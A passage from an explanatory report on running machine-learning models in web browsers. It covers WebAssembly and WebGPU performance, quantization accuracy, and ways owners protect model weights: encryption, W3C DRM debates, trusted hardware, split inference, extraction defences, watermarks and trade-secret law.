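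A model like ResNet50 may take over a second per picture if the developer compiles it into a WebAssembly module without getting both SIMD and threads to work. Threads also require the website to send particular HTTP headers, according to SitePoint. Native code is still faster, partly because its SIMD instructions can handle 256 or 512 bits at once.

These are 2024 figures for older software. Google says that LiteRT.js, its 2026 runtime, is up to three times as fast as other web runtimes on both CPU and GPU.

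#### Memory and skipped frames

Memory use rose and then levelled off for most models, but it kept rising for those that enlarge pictures. One of these, ESRGAN, is a 19 MB file but needed 6,500 MB of memory while running. Its intermediate results kept outgrowing the memory that TensorFlow.js had set aside, so the runtime kept requesting more.

Wang and colleagues also ran models on a YouTube page while a video played at 30 frames per second. The video dropped to about 24 frames per second with MobileNetV2 running in WebAssembly, and to between 11 and 17 with the model on an integrated GPU, because the page needs the same GPU to draw the video. With a discrete GPU, it stayed at 26 or 27. On a cheap laptop with only an integrated GPU, running the model in WebAssembly instead can therefore make the page smoother, even though each prediction takes longer.

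The researchers used these frame rates to simulate a model that labels a video and reuses its last answer whenever it misses a frame. With every frame processed, MobileNetV2 labelled 17.2% of frames correctly (many of the pictures were tiny). In ONNX Runtime Web, accuracy fell to 13.7% with WebAssembly, 10.5% on an integrated GPU and 15.1% on a discrete one. It fell because an old answer is often wrong for a new frame, not because the model made errors in its arithmetic.

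### Language models on WebGPU

WebAssembly barely slows a very small language model. In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) describe a web page that shows what a language model would predict at each of its layers. They timed three sizes of Pythia, a family of public models, in a Chromium browser on an Apple M1 Max. Each run processed eight tokens and read out the predictions.

| Parameters | WebGPU | WebAssembly |
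|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 63 ms | 66 ms |
| 70 million | 70 ms | 127 ms |
| 160 million | 134 ms | 316 ms |

WebGPU's lead over WebAssembly also grows with the amount of text. In *WebGPU Benchmark Results (26.69x speedup)*, oanaflores informally tested a model that turns text into numbers for search, using an older version of Chrome. One text of 512 tokens took 409 milliseconds on WebAssembly and 33 on WebGPU. With 32 texts at once, WebGPU's lead rose from 13 times to 27 times. SitePoint reports only 8 to 12 milliseconds for the same model on WebAssembly, presumably with much shorter texts.

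Chatbots need far larger models. On the fastest group of GPUs, the system that Levine and colleagues built generated over 100 tokens per second with its smaller models and about 30 with the largest. On iPhones and low-power Android devices, it generated 4 to 17 tokens per second, and only the four smallest models fitted in memory. Browsers also add safety checks that stop GPU code from reading outside its own memory. In native tests with one model, these checks slowed prompt processing by 14% or 23% on average, depending on the weight format, and text generation by at most 5%.

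Browsers also slow inference because a language model sends the GPU many small jobs for every token, and the browser validates each one. Maczan (2026), in *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*, measured this overhead at about 32 microseconds per job in Safari and 1,040 in Firefox. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, has up to 876 jobs per token, which would add up to 28 milliseconds per token in Safari and 0.9 seconds in Firefox. Consistent with this estimate, Levine and colleagues got only about 1 token per second in Firefox with a different model, compared with 52 in Chrome.

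Obfuscation that adds layers could therefore slow a model down. DynaMO, the tool that rescales weights, added as many as 30 layers. If each became one extra GPU job, each run would take about 1 millisecond longer in Safari and 31 milliseconds longer in Firefox. When Maczan merged operators in a native WebGPU program, the number of jobs fell from 876 to 564 and speed rose from 13.5 to 21.0 tokens per second. NeuroShield merges operators to hide them, so that part of its method might speed up a model on a GPU, although its developers tested it only on CPUs.

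### Rounding and compression

Compiling a model doesn't change its weights or operators, so its answers should stay the same apart from rounding. Rounding can differ because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, which makes the order of a sum matter. If it kept three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first would give 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Threads, SIMD and GPUs add numbers in different orders. Real models use more digits, so the differences are usually tiny.

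Okada and colleagues compared their page, running on WebGPU, with the original Python model at 56 points. The top prediction was the same every time, and no probability differed by more than 0.00055. But a server version that used 16-bit numbers changed 5 of the 56 predictions. On Apple GPUs, Levine and colleagues found that adding up products in 16 bits made some models produce incoherent text, so they switched those sums to 32 bits.

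Quantization changes the weights, and its effect can be much larger than the browser's. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, Yang and Liu (2026) separated the two effects by running the same quantized files of a 15-billion-parameter DNA model in Chrome and in a native program. They measured how much higher the loss was than the 16-bit original's on the same DNA sequences.

| Format | Bits per weight, roughly | Increase in Chrome | Increase in native program |
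|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 4 to 5 | 0.0212 | 0.0222 |
| Q6_K | 6 to 7 | 0.0019 | 0.0024 |
| Q8_0 | 8 to 9 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 |

An increase of 0.0212 means the model assigned about 2% less probability, on average, to the correct next piece of DNA. Chrome did no worse than the native program in any format, so quantization caused the loss, not the browser.

Eight bits are not always this harmless. When Okada and colleagues converted the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a common 8-bit format, its final top prediction matched the original's only 52% of the time. A version with a separate scale for each channel matched 71% of the time. Storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 kept all the predictions the same, but the file was twice as large, at 142 MB. (These percentages measure agreement with the original, which is itself often wrong.)

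Okada and colleagues attribute the damage to a few unusually large weights that emerge during training. If 255 steps of 0.01 cover all the weights in an array, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005. If one weight is ten times larger than the rest, the steps have to be about 0.1 to reach it, and rounding can move every other weight by up to 0.05. Q8_0 gives each block of 32 weights its own scale, so an unusually large weight affects only its own block. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results, though the models also differ greatly in size.

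A developer who compresses a model while compiling it should compare the result with the uncompressed original. Otherwise the developer could easily blame the compiler for errors that quantization caused.

### The frame rate lost by giving up the GPU

Suppose a site runs MobileNetV2 on a webcam picture. In the 2024 measurements, ONNX Runtime Web took 31.4 milliseconds per picture on a discrete GPU and 105.5 in WebAssembly with threads and SIMD. If the page does nothing else,

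1,000 / 31.4 ≈ 31.8 frames per second

1,000 / 105.5 ≈ 9.5 frames per second

Keeping the weights inside a compiled module would slow this site by about 22 frames per second, or 70%. A webcam that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33.3 milliseconds to process each one. The GPU just keeps up, while WebAssembly processes fewer than one frame in three. On the mobile devices, the same model would drop from 15.0 to 4.4 frames per second.

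This estimate assumes that the compiled module is as fast as the ordinary runtime. CustomDLCoder's 21.8% reduction in running time on a workstation would raise the rate here to about 12 frames per second, while ModelObfuscator's 61% slowdown in the later test would reduce it to about 6. Both percentages were measured outside the browser.

How much the GPU helps depends heavily on the model and the device. ResNet50 ran at 5.5 frames per second on an integrated GPU and 5.8 in WebAssembly, so a developer would lose no speed by using WebAssembly instead. The GPU also starts slowly, because the browser first has to compile its programs. MobileNetV2 took 2.9 seconds to process its first picture on the discrete GPU and 0.14 seconds in WebAssembly. When the time to load the model is included, the GPU catches up only after about 37 more pictures, so WebAssembly is faster for a site that checks a single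 photo.

Giving up the GPU can also force a developer to use a less accurate model. In 2022, Google moved Meet's background feature to the GPU on better computers. *High-Definition Segmentation in Google Meet* (Hou and Lee, 2022) reports that, on a 2018 MacBook Pro, the old model took 8.7 milliseconds in WebAssembly, while the new one took 4.3 milliseconds on the GPU, on images with four times as many pixels. The new model's outline of the person scored 96.9% for overlap with the true outline, against 94.0% for the old model's. The models differ, so the times don't isolate the effect of the GPU, but Google considered the high-resolution model too slow for many CPUs.

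### Obfuscated models in real browsers

All the browser measurements above used unprotected models. Nobody appears to have published the speed, memory use or accuracy of an obfuscated model in a browser, or compared a model compiled into WebAssembly with the same model loaded from a separate file. It is also unknown how much longer a page takes to start when its WebAssembly module contains tens of megabytes of weights, or how fast a disguised operator would run on WebGPU.

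In the 2024 study, the slowest device took up to 28 times as long as the fastest in WebAssembly and up to 19 times as long in WebGL, so averages from a few fast machines wouldn't settle these questions. A useful test would run the same model on cheap and expensive devices in four forms: an ordinary file run on the GPU, the same file run in WebAssembly, a compiled module, and a module compiled after obfuscation. All four should use the same quantization, so that any change in accuracy comes from the protection.

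## Protections other than obfuscation

An owner can also leave a model's weights unchanged and try to control who can read them or where they run. Most of these protections come from phones and servers, and only some work in an ordinary web page.

### Encrypting the model file

Encryption turns a file into bytes that look random to anyone without the key. *Encrypted Weights* (Atinov, 2026) gives working code for a web page that uses encrypted models. The developer encrypts each ONNX file with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher with a 32-byte key, and puts the result on the site. When a customer logs in, the page downloads the encrypted file and requests the key from the site's server. The page then decrypts the file with the browser's built-in cryptography functions, passes the model to ONNX Runtime Web, and overwrites its own copy with zeros.

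Encryption adds only 28 bytes to the file, 12 for a random starting value and 16 for a tag that lets the browser detect changes. The toy digit model's weight file would grow from 31,400 to 31,428 bytes. Someone without the key could no longer alter the file on a delivery network to make the model answer "3" to every picture, because decryption of the altered file would fail in the browser.

Encryption stops people who get the file without the key, but not customers, who can record the key when it arrives or copy the decrypted model when the page passes it to the runtime. Atinov accepts that a determined person can also copy the model from WebAssembly's memory, and expects them to find the key in about ten minutes if the developer writes it into the page's script instead of sending it from a server. Encrypted models on phones have the same weakness. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues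 (2025) recovered 19 of the 21 they tried, compared with 7 for an earlier tool.

Sending keys from a server is most useful for a product with paying customers. The developer can encrypt the model once with a master key, then encrypt that key separately for each customer. If a customer stops paying, the server stops sending the key, and the model won't load the next time the customer opens the page. This doesn't help if the customer has already saved the model. A customer who saved the master key can also publish it, letting anyone decrypt the file until the developer encrypts it again with a new key. JavaScript Obfuscator therefore recommends treating logins as a way to manage access, and setting prices on the assumption that customers can keep what they receive.

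Decrypting a model takes little time. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024), Nayan, Guo and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone, outside the browser. At that rate, 100 MB would take 2 seconds.

Memory could be a bigger problem, because Atinov's code holds the whole encrypted file and the whole decrypted file in memory at once, before the runtime makes its own copy. For a 200 MB model, this takes at least 400 MB, which is close to Safari's limit for a tab on an iPhone. A developer could avoid this by encrypting the model in small pieces and decrypting one at a time.

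### Asking the browser to hide the model

A browser could in principle decrypt a model without revealing it to the page or the developer tools. Browsers already do something similar for films with Encrypted Media Extensions, a W3C standard that lets a page play a video while a closed module in the browser decrypts it. This is a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what people can do with files they receive.

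#### The 2020 discussion

In the thread that dontcallmedom opened, Mayes suggested a special kind of script for running models. The server would give the page a link that works only once. The browser would download the script and run it in private memory, where neither the developer tools nor the page's other code could see it. The page would send inputs to the script and receive results. This design would hide the preprocessing and postprocessing as well as the model.

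Another participant, pyu10055, proposed a design closer to the one for films. The page would download an encrypted model and pass it to a decryption module in the browser. The module would get the key from a licence server, decrypt the model and put it in a protected execution context that no script could read. The page could then submit tensors to the model and receive answers.

A third participant, wseltzer, objected that users would have to run code they couldn't inspect, which might send out data they couldn't control. The possible harm seemed much less limited than with encrypted video. Some websites already use visitors' processors to mine cryptocurrency, and dontcallmedom feared that hidden code would make this harder to detect. Mayes replied that the hidden script could run without network access, so its only output would be a result that anyone could inspect. That would prevent direct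 uploads, but the script could still waste processing power or hide private data in a result that looks harmless.

W3C's report on the workshop described model protection as "not an easy-to-solve problem in the web context". It warned that solutions could prevent researchers from checking for security and privacy flaws, and called for more research.

#### The 2022 review

The question came up again with the Model Loader API, a proposal to let browsers load and run model files themselves. Its supporting document mentioned a "DRM-like solution" for protecting models. In *Web Machine Learning Model Loader API* (2022), several members of W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, opposed extending DRM to models, and one said that no hardware existed to support it.

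A commenter on the review pointed out that hiding a model is less dangerous than hiding a program. The file would mostly contain numbers for known operations such as multiplication, so it couldn't contain arbitrary malicious code. This partly answers wseltzer's objection, but only for a design that hides the weights and leaves the preprocessing code visible.

Yu (2022) argued in the same review that companies would not put their best models on the web without protection. Yu thought protection could be the Model Loader API's "killer feature", since protecting models was almost impossible in systems based on WebAssembly, WebGL or WebGPU. But Jonathan Bingham, the proposal's editor, expected DRM for models to take a huge amount of work. Both sides agreed to leave DRM for later, and the TAG approved the rest of the proposal with minor reservations.

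#### Where this stands in 2026

No browser appears to offer this kind of protection, and W3C doesn't seem to be developing it. According to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *Model Loader API*, work on that proposal is paused. The draft wouldn't hide a model anyway, because in its example the page's script downloads the file and passes the bytes to the browser. W3C is still developing WebNN, but there too the page's script supplies the weights.

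Some recent work would make models easier to inspect. In March 2026 the WebNN working group discussed a human-readable file format for graphs, as W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026) records. Chrome's developers have also built experimental switches that save the graph a site constructs so that other tools can open it, according to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2025). (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge.)

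Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* rule out secrecy as a goal: "It is not possible to prevent people using Chrome from seeing model weights". They say preventing this isn't feasible on the devices where Chrome runs.

### Running the model in trusted hardware

A running model's weights have to be in memory, but a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as TrustZone, keeps them in a part of memory that someone who controls the device's operating system can't read.

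#### WebAssembly in TrustZone

Arm TrustZone divides a processor's work between a Normal World, which runs an ordinary system such as Linux, and a Secure World with its own memory and a small operating system. Vandenberghe's 2026 system runs models in the Secure World. Before anyone uses the device, the model's owner burns a secret key into fuses that only the Secure World can read. The owner compiles the model to WebAssembly, encrypts it with a key derived from that secret, and sends it to the device. A program in the Secure World checks the file's signature, then decrypts and runs the model, so an attacker with full control of Linux sees only the encrypted file.

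MobileNetV2 took 5.61% longer per picture when Vandenberghe moved the WebAssembly version from Linux to the Secure World. Within the Secure World, WebAssembly had a 22% overhead compared with native code. This second figure comes from a set of general numerical programs, because the native version of MobileNetV2 was too large for the Secure World to load.

Neither figure shows all the drawbacks of protecting an ordinary native model. On Linux, native MobileNetV2 was almost twice as fast as the WebAssembly version, so switching from native code to the protected system would make each answer take about twice as long. The system also can't use the graphics processor or multiple threads, and its model converter supports only about half of ONNX's operators.

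#### ASGARD

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this overhead by running the model outside the Secure World, which typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to AI chips. It puts the model in a virtual machine, a software-based computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor, the program that controls which memory each virtual machine can use, keeps Android out of the model's memory. The hypervisor also gives the virtual machine sole use of the device's AI chip while the model runs, then resets the chip before Android can use it again.

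On a board with a Rockchip processor, ASGARD made MobileNetV1 2.01% slower, not counting the time to pass data in and out of the virtual machine. Other models initially slowed down more because the AI chip couldn't run all their operators and had to interrupt the main processor for the rest. Android handles these interrupts, so each one makes the device leave the virtual machine and return.

One text-generating model had 38 such exits and ran 33.88% slower. Moon and colleagues reordered its operators so that the main processor could run several at a time. This reduced the exits to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%. After reordering, six models ran between 1.36% faster and 6.07% slower than without protection.

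ASGARD protects against malicious software, but not against someone who tampers with the hardware. It also needs a modified hypervisor, which a website can't install.

#### Why web pages can't use this hardware

No standard browser interface lets a page load a program into TrustZone or a protected virtual machine. The hardware's checks would be another obstacle. In Vandenberghe's system, the Secure World accepts only programs signed by the model's owner, who set up the device in advance. A website can't set up its visitors' devices this way.

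Even if browsers gave pages access to a TEE, the site would have to check that it was sending the decryption key to a real one. Otherwise a visitor could write a program that imitates a TEE, receive the key and decrypt the model. WaTZ, an earlier system that Vandenberghe built on, checks this through remote attestation, which requires the device to prove what hardware and software it is running before it receives any secrets. Browsers would need to offer websites similar proof without making visitors easier to track.

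### Splitting the model between browser and server

With split inference, the browser runs the first part of a model and sends the intermediate result to a server, which runs the rest. Someone who copies everything in the browser gets only part of the model. Participants in the 2020 discussion suggested keeping the most valuable parts on the server and running the parts that need privacy or a quick response in the browser. Websites can already do this with an ordinary runtime and network requests.

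Keeping a model's last layers on the server works best when the value is in those layers. If a developer took a public model and trained only its last layers, everything the developer added can stay on the server. But if the developer trained every layer, a thief could attach new final layers to the stolen ones and train those, probably with less data than a whole model would need.

A rough calculation shows the cost in delay. SSD-MobileNetV1, one of the models that Moon and colleagues tested, takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Partway through, it produces 512 grids of 14 × 14 numbers, or 100,352 numbers. At 8 bits each, they take up about 100 KB. On a connection that uploads 10 million bits per second, sending them takes

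100,352 × 8 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.08 seconds

which limits the page to about 12 pictures per second. The server's own work and the time for signals to travel add to the delay. Later in the model there are 1,024 grids of 7 × 7 numbers, which would take half as long to send. But if the developer splits the model there, more of its layers are in the browser for a visitor to copy.

Splitting also sacrifices some privacy. The server receives intermediate results instead of the picture itself, but one attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed reconstructs pictures from such results. The application stops working offline, and the owner again pays for a server whenever someone uses it.

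JavaScript Obfuscator describes another way to share the work. The browser's model gives a quick first answer, and the server checks any answer that affects something important, such as a price or access to restricted content.

### Keeping the whole model on a server

If the entire model stays on a server, visitors can't copy its weights, calculate its exact gradients or change it, unless they break into the server. But the owner gives up the advantages of running it in the browser, such as privacy for users and lower server costs. Discord, for example, would have to collect the face videos used in its age check, which it wants to avoid holding.

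A competitor can still train an imitation of the model on the server's answers. Nayan and colleagues review several defences against this. PRADA raises an alarm if the pattern of a user's queries looks unnatural. Prediction Poisoning slightly changes the probabilities in each answer to mislead whoever trains on them. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers only to inputs unlike those the model was designed for.

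In the original experiments, Prediction Poisoning reduced the imitation's accuracy by up to 65% and the accuracy of the owner's model by 1% to 2%. Adaptive Misinformation reduced the imitation's accuracy to 14.3%. When Nayan and colleagues tested both on standard research models, the owner's model lost less than 1% in accuracy. Prediction Poisoning produced worse imitations, while Adaptive Misinformation needed less computing power.

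An attacker who queries the model with ordinary public pictures may not trigger PRADA's alarm, and an honest user with an unusual picture may get a misleading answer. These defences also need to run on a server, because a visitor could remove the code if it ran in a browser and collect the unaltered answers.

### Trying published defences on real models

Nayan and colleagues also checked whether other people can use published defences. They looked for each project's code, and two graduate students then spent up to a week trying to reproduce its results. Of the 25 defences the study lists, 18 had code available, and the students reproduced 16.

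The students had the most success reproducing simple defences. They reproduced all seven defences that encrypt or convert an app's model files, and companies maintain most of those seven. They also reproduced four of the five that defend against copying a model through queries, but only five of the 13 that rely on isolated hardware or hide information that leaks while a model runs.

Some defences were not ready for use even though their results could be reproduced. ShadowNet, which divides a model between a TEE and a graphics processor, worked with the models from its own paper, but it took a lot of manual work to set up, and the researchers could not test it on models from real apps. Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation produced errors when the researchers tried to load such models.

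Attacks were even harder to reproduce, and the students succeeded with 8 of the 25 on the study's list. The researchers also tried to recover ten encrypted models from the memory of real apps and recovered none completely. Some apps required a phone number or bank account from a particular country, which would not stop a competitor who lives there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues later recovered 19 of 21 models, which suggests that the earlier failures were due more to the tool than to encryption.

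None of these tests used a browser. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues found that defences for models on phones still give only partial protection and substantially reduce speed and ease of use.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy of a model. It can provide evidence of copying, but doesn't prevent it. One common method gives the model a harmless backdoor. For example, the owner might train a digit classifier to answer "3" when a picture of a 7 has a certain small square in the corner. If a competitor's product makes the same strange mistake, it probably contains the owner's model.

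THEMIS adds watermarks to models already in phone apps, without the original training data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed it for app stores, because many app developers don't know how to watermark a model. THEMIS extracts the TFLite model, rebuilds it in an editable form, changes the weights of one late layer and puts the model back into the app.

For a layer that computes z = xW + b, the tool collects the inputs x that reach the layer when the model sees marked pictures. It then swaps two scores in each output. If a marked 7 scored 6 for "7" and 1 for "3", the new target is 1 for "7" and 6 for "3". With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the target scores as the rows of Z′, the new weights are

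W′ = X⁺ · (Z′ − b)

where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which does the job of dividing by X even when exact division is impossible. The result is the set of weights that comes closest to producing the target scores. This takes a single calculation instead of repeated training.

The researchers tested three types of image classifier on four sets of pictures. The table shows how often marked pictures triggered the chosen answer and how much accuracy the models lost on normal pictures.

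| Data available to the tool | Marked pictures recognised | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All the training pictures | 92.6% to 98.8% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 10% of them | 86.6% to 95.0% | 1.9 to 6.7 |
| None (synthetic pictures instead) | 80.1% to 89.6% | 3.5 to 12.8 |

A suspect model is judged a copy if it gives the chosen answer for at least 40% of the marked pictures. This threshold is based on a comparison of 100 watermarked models with 100 unmarked ones.

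THEMIS also watermarked the models in 327 of 403 real apps (81.14%). Those apps still ran and their watermarks worked, but the success rate doesn't measure whether the watermarks would survive a thief's attempts to remove them. Most failures came from apps that resist repackaging or from encrypted models that the tool couldn't extract.

The marks survived three attacks that train an imitation on the model's outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether retraining the copied model would remove the marks, because they considered phone models impossible to retrain. That assumption is doubtful, because REOM converts most TFLite models into PyTorch models with gradients, which a thief could continue training.

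A website's owner can use watermarks today without THEMIS, because anyone with the original model and data can add the mark during training. The mark is in the weights, so it works in any file format and doesn't require a special runtime. To check a suspected copy for the mark, the owner must be able to query it. Watermarks also pose a risk for models that guard something, because anyone who discovers the mark can use it to force a wrong answer.

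### Licences and trade-secret law

A watermark is of limited use unless the owner has a legal claim against the copier. One possible basis for a claim is a licence that forbids copying or reverse engineering, which a site can ask visitors to accept when they log in. As a contract, the licence binds the people who accept it, but someone who later gets the file from another person may never have agreed to it.

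Copyright could also apply to those people, but it is unclear whether it protects a model's weights. US copyright law protects creative work by human authors, and a training program calculates the weights automatically. The page's own code is more likely to be protected.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that others can't easily discover it by proper means. Under the Act, reverse engineering is not an improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also lets people learn a secret by studying or taking apart a publicly available product.

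An owner who puts an unencrypted model on a public page would have trouble arguing that its weights are still secret. Encryption, logins and terms that forbid reverse engineering would strengthen a trade secret claim, even though they don't stop a determined customer from copying the file. US law also restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but this would help the owner only if copyright protects something in the encrypted file.

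According to JavaScript Obfuscator, sending a model to visitors' browsers counts as distributing it, so an owner who builds on someone else's model must comply with the original licence's conditions on redistribution and attribution.

Warden (2022), in *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?*, draws on experience with hundreds of teams that released AI products. Warden advises companies to treat model files like compiled programs and training data like source code. A software company can license a compiled program and keep the source code private. Similarly, training data that never leaves the company can remain a trade secret even after someone copies the model.
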